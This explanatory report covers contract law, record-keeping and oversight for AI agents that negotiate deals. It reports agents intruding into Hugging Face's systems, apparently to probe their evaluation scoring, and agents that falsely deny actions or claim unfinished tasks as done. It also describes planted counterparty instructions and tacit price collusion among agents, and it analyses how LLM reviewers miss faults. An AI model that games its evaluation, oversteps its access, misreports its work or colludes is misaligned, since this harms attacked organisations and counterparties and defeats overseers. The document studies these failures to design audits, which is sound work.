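All these methods assume that the investigator knows whose logs to examine. In the server purchase, the investigator can learn this from the marketplace's verified accounts. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how long it can take to find out elsewhere. Both were intrusions into other organisations' systems, not negotiations, so they are evidence here only of delays in attribution and notification.

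The first was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI wrote that it had found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The second involved a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access.

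The operator's logs made it possible to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack in detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR was less certain about the motive, but concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the software that scored their evaluation worked.

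Hugging Face noticed the attack, but the messages that explained it were in OpenAI's systems. Similarly, a seller's instructions to its agent stay in the seller's systems.

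## Who is bound by the deal, and who must keep the records?

The three likely causes of the unauthorised server purchase were all on the buyer's side, but whether the buyer owes the seller $14,500 depends on contract law. Lawmakers and judges developed most of the relevant rules for people or for much simpler software. Separate rules specify which records each company must keep, and they cover less of what an arbitrator would need.

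### Can two agents make a contract?

In most of the United States, two companies' agents can make a binding contract that no human has read. This rule comes mainly from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* enacts this rule in the same words. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

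UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person's review. In an example from the official comments, a carmaker's computer orders parts when its data falls within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. The comments treat such a program as a tool, so the company that uses it is responsible for the results. They also discuss future software that learns from experience and acts autonomously, and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly. An agent built on a language model fits the definition, although it is much less predictable than the carmaker's computer.

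Section 14 removes only the objection that no human took part. Ordinary contract law still decides whether "we accept" was an acceptance and what the agents agreed to. In the dispute over the 30 June deadline, a court could look at the two companies' earlier dealings and at what "deadline" usually means in their trade. If they had completed ten earlier orders in which it meant the day of arrival, the records of those orders would help the buyer.

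The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule with an explicit condition. According to the text on Justia, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, "so long as" the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The seller in the server purchase would therefore have to show that the agent's action was attributable to the buyer. Under UETA, it could use any kind of evidence, including the marketplace account or the agent's signature. If a thief had used the agent's stolen credentials, the acceptance would not be the buyer's act, but a strong security procedure would make a claim of theft harder to believe.

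UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) goes into more detail. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and the UN Information Service (2024) describes the text as covering contracts made with AI and transactions between machines. It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 settles whose action it was in this order:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies.
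2. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not, by itself, a reason to deny that the action was theirs.

The buyer in the server purchase could not get out of the deal just by arguing that it never expected its agent to spend $14,500. But UNCITRAL leaves other rules about the consequences of attribution in place, and Article 8 has a separate rule for unexpected actions. Broadly, a counterparty may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A seller offering servers at a normal price would have little reason to suspect that the buyer did not expect the purchase.

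### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known ruling on mistakes in contracts made by computer programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program that normally set its prices from other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, B2C2's programmer had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

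In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its supply of outside prices, and most orders disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's software then wrongly calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price of about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

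Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a unilateral mistake, which is one party's mistake about a fundamental term. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that, at common law in Singapore, the other party must have actually known of the mistake for the contract to be void. Judges can also set a contract aside under more flexible rules if the other party should have known of the mistake and took unfair advantage of it.

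A majority of four judges rejected the defence and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would never trade for them at such prices. One reason for the ruling was that this was a mistake about how the platform worked, as a summary by Asia Law Network notes, and not about a term of the contract.

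The majority also had to decide whose knowledge counted, since no person at B2C2 had made the trades. It chose that of the programmer, Mr Boonen. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that it did so because the program was deterministic, meaning it followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. Its behaviour therefore reflected choices its programmer had already made.

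The test was whether the programmer, Mr Boonen, had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and had acted to exploit this. The trial judge had considered only what Mr Boonen was thinking when he wrote the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the Court of Appeal also considered his state of mind up to the moment each contract was made. A programmer who later noticed that the program was exploiting a fault could not rely on his earlier ignorance. The court found that Mr Boonen had not known of any mistake.

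The fifth judge, Lord Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

### Why language models don't fit the test

Mr Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin, so a court could ask him why. In the server purchase, the seller's agent arrived at $14,500 after several days of messages without anyone choosing that price, and it might have asked for a different one if the seller had run it again. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* makes the same distinction and considers what happens to the law of mistake when such systems run without a human involved.

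It is also unclear who would count as the programmer. An AI company trained the model, a software vendor may have built the agent, and an employee of the seller wrote its instructions. The AI company doesn't know about the negotiation. The employee is the closest match, but an instruction such as "get a good price" is almost no evidence of whether the buyer was making a mistake. Under a strict version of the Quoine test, a seller could therefore exploit an obvious error through its agent but not through a salesperson.

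Suppose the buyer's agent had written, "Our budget has been cut to $10,000, but my system still permits $20,000." A salesperson who read that and closed at $14,500 would have known about the problem. But the message went to the seller's agent, and no person at the seller saw it. A court could treat the company as having the information its agent received, much as it often does with employees. Or it could adopt Lord Mance's approach and ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same messages.

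Lord Mance's approach seems better suited to language models because it requires no finding about what a model knew. It also removes the incentive to leave transcripts unread, which companies have if only a person's actual knowledge counts. But the approach depends on having the messages, so a seller that deleted them would make the case against it harder to prove.

### The server purchase in court

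On the basic facts, the buyer would probably be bound. When a human employee exceeds a private limit, the company is usually still bound under the rule of apparent authority if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee could make the deal. The buyer had registered its agent with the marketplace, given it a valid account and let it negotiate for days. The seller could not see the limit and had no reason to be suspicious of a $14,500 deal for servers. A court that treated the agent as a tool, rather than like an employee, would reach the same result more directly, because the acceptance would be the buyer's own act.

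The law of mistake would not help the buyer much, because the buyer was wrong about what its agent was allowed to spend, not about the price in the contract, and the seller didn't know. UETA lets an individual undo a mistake made when dealing with a company's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the agent gave no chance to correct it. That rule doesn't cover an error by the buyer's own agent.

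Another UETA rule applies when two companies have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors in transmission. If the buyer's $13,500 counter-offer had arrived as $135,000 and the seller had skipped the agreed check that would have caught the error, the buyer could avoid the consequences of that error. The outdated limit was not an error in transmission, because the seller received the same message that the buyer's agent sent.

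The result could change with other facts. The table gives likely outcomes under general principles, which differ between countries.

| What the records show | Is the buyer bound? |
|---|---|
| The seller had no sign that the limit had changed | Probably |
| The buyer told the seller about the $10,000 limit before the acceptance | Probably not, because the seller could no longer reasonably rely on the agent's authority |
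| A notice of the new limit reached the seller's system, but no person or agent opened it | Uncertain |
| The companies had agreed that each acceptance needs a fresh approval, and this one had none | Probably not |
| The seller's agent planted an instruction to accept | The buyer has good grounds to escape |

The third case is uncertain because a party can receive a notice without knowing what it contains. Under UETA, a message is received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody is aware of it. The legal effect of receipt depends on other law. An automatic acknowledgement proves that something arrived but not that it matched what the buyer sent, so the buyer would want a receipt that includes a hash of the notice.

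A buyer that is bound by the deal may still owe less than the full price. If it refused the servers, under US sales law the seller could generally resell them and claim the difference between the contract price and the resale price, plus its costs. A seller that resold them for $14,000 would have lost about $500 plus the cost of the resale. The dispute might then be too small to justify expert analysis of either agent.

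### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can agree in advance to change many of these outcomes. A buyer and seller that deal regularly could agree that an acceptance above $10,000 counts only if the buyer's system signed an approval in the previous ten minutes. Under UNCITRAL's Article 7, this procedure would replace the default rule that an agent's action is attributed to whoever uses the agent. The seller would then bear the loss if it shipped without an approval. UETA also lets companies vary many of its rules, but they cannot remove the individual's right to undo a slip or exclude the law of mistake.

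On a marketplace, the platform's terms can do the same for companies that have no contract with each other yet. The terms might make each company responsible for everything done through its account, which favours the seller in the server purchase. They might instead provide a cooling-off period, or make a lower limit take effect when the buyer registers it in a shared log. A marketplace that wrote its terms mainly to protect itself could leave both companies with the loss even if its own software had failed to deliver a notice.

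The buyer may also try to recover the loss from the vendor that supplied its agent, but a liability clause often caps what the vendor has to pay. If, hypothetically, the vendor charged $100 a month and limited its liability to one year's fees, the buyer could recover at most $1,200 of the $4,500 by which the deal exceeded the limit. The vendor could also argue that the agent did what the buyer asked, since the buyer itself entered the $20,000 limit.

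A precise specification would make the buyer's claim much stronger. Mondaq's guide to hiring firms that build and integrate agents recommends that the contract specify which decisions an agent may make and where a human still has to review them. If the contract had also required the agent to recheck its limit before every commitment, the vendor would have breached it when the agent failed to do so. Without that requirement, the buyer would have to argue that a competent vendor would have included the check anyway.

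Mondaq also describes different ways to pay such a firm. In an "assist" arrangement, the firm works under the company's direction without promising a result, and the company bears the risk of delays and overspending. In a "deliver" arrangement, the firm receives a fixed or milestone-based price for an agreed result. Neither arrangement covers who pays if the finished agent makes a bad deal, so the company needs a separate clause for this.

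The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in contracts with agent vendors. Logging matters because the vendor may hold the only copy of the agent's prompts and tool results. Without those records, a buyer will struggle to explain its own side of the deal, let alone investigate the seller's.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known logging rules, but they apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs that it controls. Article 26 imposes the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose,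 and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

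Most procurement agents would probably fall outside the high-risk class even then. The list of uses covers areas such as education, employment, credit for individuals, policing and border control, where a decision can seriously affect a person's rights or safety. It doesn't include buying servers from another company. But an agent that chose between individual freelancers might come under the employment category, and one that checked the creditworthiness of sole traders might come under credit. Companies therefore need to look at what each agent does and can't rely on the label "procurement".

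Even if the Act applied, it wouldn't solve the arbitrator's problem. The logs are meant to help identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 give a counterparty no general right to see them. Six months is also short for commercial disputes, which can begin long after delivery, for example when a server fails under a three-year warranty.

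### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or AI AGENT Act, is a bill written specifically for agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, three weeks after releasing a discussion draft. None of its duties are law. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and expects it to change there.

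The U.S. Senate discussion draft would let people use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Providers of such agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, and each agent would owe its user duties of care and loyalty.

Two duties in the draft bear directly on audit trails:

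- **Records.** The agent must keep real-time records of what it does for the user and provide them on request. This excludes any records that the user has told it to delete.
- **Delegation.** The agent may not pass on its authority to anyone else, or to another organisation's AI system, without the user's express, specific and revocable permission. Whoever receives the authority then owes the user the same duties.

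The delegation rule would close a gap in AP2, because the first agent could not pass on a shopping task without permission and the second agent would also have to keep records. The draft would also give NIST 180 days to identify or develop standards for limited and revocable delegation, real-time withdrawal and auditable records. This overlaps with NIST's existing work on agents' identities.

The record rule would help a consumer who wanted to know why an agent had bought the wrong shirt. It would help a seller much less, because only the user can demand the records under the rule, and a user who expected a dispute could have ordered the agent to delete them beforehand. Contracts and terms of service can't remove the agent's duties, but the duty to keep records itself includes an exception for deletion ordered by the user.

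*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the bill as covering consumer-facing agents. The draft also limits its definition of a platform to consumer-facing services, so a specialist marketplace for server hardware would almost certainly be outside it. A small business that bought supplies on a huge retail site might be able to claim the right to use an agent, although the provision's heading refers to an individual's right.

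Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't determine when an agent legally binds its user, or how to divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent with valid credentials acts without authority. The bill would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses from agents that act because of fraud, misuse or genuine mistake. The server purchase would be a good example for the group to consider, but the group's proposals would not be rules.

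### Accounting records and evidence

The duties most likely to apply to the server purchase are general accounting duties, which apply whether or not AI is involved. Companies generally have to keep accounting records that explain their transactions, often for several years. If the buyer's shares trade on a US stock exchange, the Securities Exchange Act requires it to keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. The Act also requires internal controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation.

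That second requirement fits the server purchase. If an auditor found that the purchasing agent could act for days on an outdated limit, that would be a weakness in the buyer's controls, even if every invoice was correct. One $14,500 purchase is unlikely to matter to a large company's accounts, but the same fault in hundreds of agents might.

Some countries also require businesses to keep correspondence. German commercial law requires merchants to keep, for six years, the business letters they receive and copies of those they send. This could cover agents' messages about a sale, since the rule depends on a letter's content, not its author. It wouldn't cover the agents' instructions or the search results they didn't use.

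In the United States, UETA lets companies meet most retention duties with electronic records, provided the records accurately reflect the final information and remain accessible. According to its comments, a company may replace its technology at least once during the 5 to 10 years it has to keep many records, so it has to be able to move old files to new systems. For agents' records, it also has to move any software it needs to read them.

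UETA doesn't require a company to retain information whose sole purpose is to enable a record to be sent or received. This exception might cover message IDs and trace IDs, yet an arbitrator may need them to match the two companies' logs. UETA's drafters advise keeping such information because nobody can know in advance what will be relevant.

Under UETA, a sender that prevents the recipient from storing an electronic record can't enforce that record against the recipient. A seller might therefore be unable to rely on warranty exclusions that it sent as a link to a file the buyer's agent could view but not download.

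Once a lawsuit is likely, companies in the United States also have to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise one that deletes it. Each side can then demand documents from the other. This is the main legal route to the instructions given to the seller's agent, which no protocol reveals. But the duty usually starts only when a company expects a dispute, and by then the agent's prompts and the model version it used may be gone. Arbitrators often allow narrower demands than courts do, so companies that plan to arbitrate should agree on access to records in their contract.

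### Who runs the orchestration layer?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to assigning responsibility for a record that connects different organisations' logs. More than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries contributed to the report. A companion report on agents includes auditability among its ten principles. It recommends that the company that develops an agent build logging that covers inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and that the company that deploys it configure the logs, protect them from tampering and monitor them.

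When several agents work together, the report makes "whoever operates the orchestration layer" responsible for keeping audit trails coherent "across agents and organisational boundaries". This layer is the software that assigns tasks to agents and passes work between them. The rule is sensible if one company's software directs everyone else's agents. For example, a retailer whose system gives tasks to its carriers' agents knows which agents took part and can require them all to use the same identifiers.

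In the server purchase, nobody clearly has that role. The buyer's software directs the buyer's purchasing and hardware agents, and the seller's software directs the seller's agent. The marketplace hosts both sides and verifies their accounts, but it doesn't direct either side's agents. Without a marketplace, there are only two orchestration layers exchanging messages.

If either the buyer or the seller kept the joint record, one side of the dispute would hold the official record. One could argue equally well for either. The buyer's agent started the conversation and made the requests, while under A2A the seller's server creates the task ID and decides what goes into the task's history.

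Two independent companies therefore need an agreement to apply the principle. If they use a marketplace, the marketplace is the best choice to combine their records, even though it doesn't orchestrate the agents in the usual sense. If they deal directly, they can exchange signed hashes of their own logs, but they also have to agree on who will combine the logs in a dispute. A contract could also name an independent record-keeper, though few companies would pay for one to cover small orders.

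Bengio and colleagues present their report as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it creates no legal duty. They also say regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That seems overstated, because the official texts they cite on this point, from the EU, China and the OECD, call for logs or traceability, but none of the passages they quote requires tampering to be detectable.

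### Is new law needed?

The case for leaving the law on contract formation alone is fairly strong. UETA has allowed computers to make contracts since 1999, and its drafters expected software to become more autonomous. Most of the majority's reasoning in Quoine also assumes that judges can adapt existing principles. Companies that dislike the default rules can write their own, and a detailed statute could soon be out of date. A law that let buyers out of a contract whenever an agent behaved unexpectedly would be especially harmful, because sellers could no longer rely on any acceptance that a person hadn't confirmed.

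The current law is weakest on the question of whose knowledge counts. Judges can work it out, but each answer will take an expensive lawsuit, and courts in different countries may disagree. UNCITRAL's approach to unexpected actions would give companies more certainty without changing much else. The test is what the counterparty knew or should have known, so a court would not have to identify a programmer whose knowledge counts.

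The argument for new law is stronger for records. Contracts can require good records only between companies that have thought about the problem and have the bargaining power to insist on a solution. A small supplier can't make a large retailer keep the instructions it gave its agent. Companies also have a reason to keep less, because any record they hold might help the other side in court. Existing record-keeping duties were designed for invoices and letters, and a company can meet them in full even if it has deleted everything its agent considered before making a deal.

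Opponents can reply that nobody yet knows how to keep some of the records that a law might demand. Goodman (2026), a law professor, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that there is no reliable way today to explain why an agent acted, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. A law that required such explanations would mostly produce plausible ones of uncertain accuracy. Goodman doesn't think this rules out legislation, because a legal requirement can push companies to develop the missing technology if the responsible agency has the capacity to enforce it. But she has doubts about the FTC's independence.

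A narrower duty would avoid most of that difficulty. It could require a company that lets an agent make commitments above a certain value to keep the messages exchanged and a record of the agent's authority at the time, including every change to it, and to produce these records to an arbitrator or court. Existing software can store all of this. The company could still hide its agent's limits from the counterparty, and a high enough threshold would exempt companies that use agents only to reorder office supplies. The threshold would be hard to set, because a sum like the $14,500 in the server purchase is a serious loss for a small business but too little for many large companies to investigate.

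## What can check the exchanges when no human reads each one?

A company that keeps every message its agents send and receive still has to find the few that matter. Suppose a large buyer's agents take part in a million exchanges with suppliers each year, and one in every 1,000 contains a fault, such as a price above the agent's limit. Nobody is going to read all million, so the company has to decide which exchanges people should read, what software can check, and which deals should wait until someone has checked them.

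### What random review can find

If a fraction p of the exchanges is faulty and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty exchange is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the fault rate p is 0.001 and a reviewer checks a random sample of n = 3,000 exchanges, the chance that the sample includes at least one fault is about 95%. If the reviewer finds no faults in n exchanges, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 exchanges, that limit is one in 1,000, so a million exchanges could still contain hundreds of faults.

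A sample can reveal one fault and still miss most of the others. The buyer's million exchanges contain about 1,000 faulty ones, and a sample of 3,000 would include about three of them. Reading the whole sample at five minutes per exchange would take 250 hours. The formula is also correct only if the reviewer recognises every fault. If half of them look normal to the reviewer, the chance of noticing at least one falls to 78%.

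Random review can estimate how often routine faults occur, but it will probably miss rare, expensive ones. If one exchange in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one, and the buyer would have to read about 300,000 exchanges for a 95% chance. Only about ten exchanges a year would go this badly wrong, but one of them could cost more than all the minor faults combined.

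For these, the company should read the exchanges where an error would cost most or seems most likely. It could select large deals, deals with new suppliers, prices far from what it paid last time, and negotiations in which someone changed the agent's permissions. The last rule would have selected the server purchase, as long as the selection software could read the permissions system.

Such rules find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of, so the company should also keep reading a random sample of everything else. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing random samples with known probabilities of selection. A company can then read expensive deals more often and still estimate its total number of faults, by dividing the faults it finds in each group by that group's chance of review. The figures in this example are invented:

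| Value of the deal | Chance of review | Faults found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 10% | 3 | 30 |
| Below $1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

The last estimate is very rough because it is based on a single fault. But a company that reviewed only its large deals would have no estimate for the small ones.

### Checks before a deal becomes binding

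Because a buyer usually can't reverse a deal alone, Reid and colleagues recommend several checks that take place before the deal is final. The checks differ in how much they slow the agents down, and some would not have stopped the server purchase.

| Check | Would it have stopped the server purchase? | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval above a set value | Probably, if the threshold was below $14,500 and the manager read the request | Minutes to days for each deal above the threshold |
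| Structured acknowledgement of terms | Not by itself, because both agents would have confirmed $14,500 | Seconds for each deal |
| Clearance period | Only if a person or program compared the deal with the new limit in time | The whole period for each deal it covers |

An approval threshold has to be separate from the agent's spending limit. If the buyer had required approval only for prices above the limit the agent had on file, the $14,500 deal would have gone through. An agent can also stay below a threshold by splitting the purchase into two orders of $7,250, even if nobody intended it to avoid the check. The threshold should apply to the total the agent spends with a supplier over, say, a week.

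A lower approval threshold catches more errors but sends more requests to the same people. A manager can compare each request with the budget when there are five a day, but will probably approve most of them unread when there are 200. Before choosing a threshold, the company can avoid this by counting how many of last year's deals would have needed approval. It also has to allow for quotations that expire while the manager is asleep.

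In a structured acknowledgement, each agent states the goods, quantity, price and delivery terms in a fixed format before committing. Software compares the two statements and holds the deal if they differ. This would catch the misunderstanding about the 30 June deadline if the format had separate fields for dispatch and arrival. However, a language model can fill in the form by copying its counterparty's wording. The check would be stronger if each company's order system generated the statement from what it was about to book, because the two statements would then show different dates.

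A clearance period, or cooling-off period, might last 24 hours. The manager in the server purchase would have had no particular reason to check the price in that time, so a program that checked every pending deal against the current limits would be more reliable.

A clearance period ties up the seller's stock and lets the buyer cancel, blaming its agent, if another supplier cuts its price overnight. A marketplace could limit such cancellations by charging a fee or by accepting only listed reasons, such as the agent's lack of authority, shown by a dated record.

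For routine orders, it seems enough to compare the terms automatically and recheck the agent's authority. Human approval and clearance periods are worth the delay when a deal is large or hard to reverse.

### A program that sets the price

Another option is to let the agents talk but take the binding price out of their hands. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration of this by the IT services company. The arbiter is a program with fixed rules that both sides use, unlike the human arbitrator who would settle a dispute. It works like this:

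1. The buyer's side creates a mandate with the product it wants and its maximum price, which stays private. Nobody can change the mandate afterwards.
2. The agents may discuss products and prices, but any price they mention is only for information.
3. The buyer's agent asks the arbiter to open a negotiation. Conventional software on the seller's side submits a sealed bid, so the seller's language model can't choose the number.
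4. The arbiter returns either a binding offer or "no agreement".
5. The buyer approves an offer in a separate step, and only then does the system reserve the money and complete the purchase.

Let S be the seller's minimum price and U the buyer's maximum or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. If S is no higher than U, the arbiter chooses the price that maximises:

(U − price) × (price − S)

The first bracket is the buyer's gain and the second is the seller's. Their product is largest when the two gains are equal, so the price is halfway between U and S, rounded down to a whole cent. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution with equal bargaining power.

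In Cognizant's example, a holiday package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller's minimum is $910 and the buyer's maximum is $1,000. The arbiter sets the price at $955, which leaves each side $45 better off than at its limit. If the buyer's maximum were $900, there would be no agreement.

An auditor could easily check such a deal, because the same inputs always give the same price. The agents also can't talk each other into a bad price, which experiments have shown to be a risk. But this is a vendor's demonstration built around travel bookings, and Cognizant gives no performance figures.

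The arbiter also protects private limits less well than it appears to. Neither agent receives the other side's limit, but Cognizant acknowledges that the final price can reveal something about it. In the example, the price reveals the limit exactly. A seller that knows the formula can double the $955 price and subtract its own minimum of $910 to get the buyer's maximum of $1,000. The buyer can work out the seller's minimum in the same way. If the catalogue price had been below the buyer's maximum, the seller would have learned only that the buyer could afford the catalogue price.

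Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a hotel demonstration that restricts repeated negotiations for the same booking, so an agent can't find the hotel's minimum price by trying one offer after another. The restriction doesn't help once a negotiation succeeds, because the agent can calculate the minimum from a single agreed price.

Both sides also have a reason to misstate their limits. A buyer that gave its maximum as $940 instead of $1,000 would pay $925 and save $30. If the seller also overstated its minimum as $960, there would be no deal, even though both companies would have gained from one. Cognizant concedes that the formula doesn't ensure truthful bids.

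Suppose the seller in the server purchase had a catalogue price of $16,000 and a minimum of $13,000. The arbiter would also have set the price at $14,500 with the original $20,000 limit, and would have found no agreement with the corrected one. But the manager's correction would have counted only if the buyer had cancelled the old mandate and created a new one, because nobody can edit a mandate. The arbiter's main advantage here is speed, since a limit is less likely to become outdated during a calculation than during a negotiation lasting days.

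Whoever runs the arbiter learns both companies' stated limits, even when the companies fail to reach a deal. Cognizant expects the operators to be third-party companies that both sides trust, and warns that an arbiter could become a bottleneck. A marketplace could run the arbiter, but it could also use the limits to advise sellers on how much more to charge, and it would profit from doing so if it earned a commission. An independent operator with a fixed fee per negotiation would have less reason to misuse the information. An outside auditor would still have to confirm that the operator was running the published program.

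The formula includes only price. Cognizant lists timing, quality, cancellation terms and risk among the factors the formula may leave out. It could suit a purchase of standard servers if the companies had already agreed on the warranty and delivery terms, but not a deal in which a better warranty might justify a higher price.

### Can a language model review the exchanges?

Many deals will involve text that fixed rules can't assess, such as a seller's claims about its product. A company can have a language model, which researchers call an LLM judge, read every exchange and flag suspicious ones. The measured error rates of LLM judges vary widely.

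The most discouraging results are in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which compared the built-in reviewer of an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand with people who read the full transcripts of test conversations. In one batch, the reviewer caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it caught none of 23 defects.

The main cause was the way the review was set up, not poor reading by the model. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the confirmation of an order, but the scoring form had no category for either, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The scores also had no effect on whether a conversation passed, because the software failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A purchasing company could make the same mistake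 with a much better model. Its reviewer needs categories for the agent's authority and the agreed terms, and a serious flag has to put the deal on hold.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the reviewer was better at catching faults visible in one message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than faults that emerge over several messages. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the basket and then confirmed the order. The server purchase is similar, because the acceptance looks fine until someone compares it with the correction.

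Language-model reviewers find more faults when combined with conventional software. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted known faults into records of AI agents performing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker found 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models found 87%, and the two together found 97%. The combined figure is about what one would expect if the two methods missed faults independently of each other. However, inserted faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones, as researchers found with tests of failure attribution.

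A reviewer also needs to see what the agent did, because what it wrote may be false. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) examined 287 cases in which simulated banking agents broke a conduct rule. In 26.1% of them, two reviewing models agreed that the agent had falsely denied its action to the customer. The customer's scripted follow-up question was worded as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged some of these denials.

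Agents also claim to have finished tasks that they haven't. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the rate of false claims ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model, and reviewing models tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success. Simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best reviewing model for the same amount of human checking. The rate was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44% to 52% in settings without one. The tasks differed too, so verification may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a company should give its reviewer the order records and permission changes along with the messages.

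False alarms matter as much as missed faults when faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 87% of faults and wrongly flags 5% (an invented figure) of good exchanges. Among the buyer's million exchanges, it would correctly flag 870 and wrongly flag almost 50,000. Fewer than 2% of the flagged exchanges would contain a fault, and people would need more than 4,000 hours to read them all.

A reviewer can also miss problems and still have high accuracy. In this example, one that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time and find nothing. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues in which language models rejected fewer than a quarter of bad answers.

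A company could correct its fault count if it knew its reviewer's error rates. If a reviewer flagged 2% of exchanges, caught 22% of faults and never raised a false alarm, the true fault rate would be about 9%. This correction doesn't help when the reviewer flags nothing. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* also shows that error rates measured on one agent don't generally apply to another, because they can depend on the records the reviewer reads. People therefore have to check a new random sample whenever the company changes its agent's model or the kind of deals it makes.

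Reid and colleagues warn that a reviewer can also make the same errors as the system it evaluates or agree with it too readily, though they do not say how often this happens. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of deals and an unrelated reviewer misses 13% of those mistakes, 0.13% of deals contain an unnoticed mistake. If the reviewer and the agent run on the same model and misread the same clause in the same way, the figure could be close to 1%.

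Using another provider's model as the reviewer should help, but it doesn't remove every shared weakness. The reviewer reads the same messages as the agent, so an instruction planted by a counterparty can reach both. The company should let the reviewer hold a deal but never release one that a fixed rule has blocked.

### Harm that no company's own log shows

All the checks so far look for faults that a company could find in its own records. But five suppliers' agents could each quote a buyer too high a price without any of them exceeding its authority or misstating a fact. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that economists call it autonomous algorithmic collusion when algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude.

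Sellers' agents can keep prices high without exchanging any messages. Each agent observes that rivals quickly match a price cut, so cutting prices gains nothing, and often follow an increase. Every seller's log then shows a sensible response to the market. The sellers profit from the high prices, so they have little reason to investigate them.

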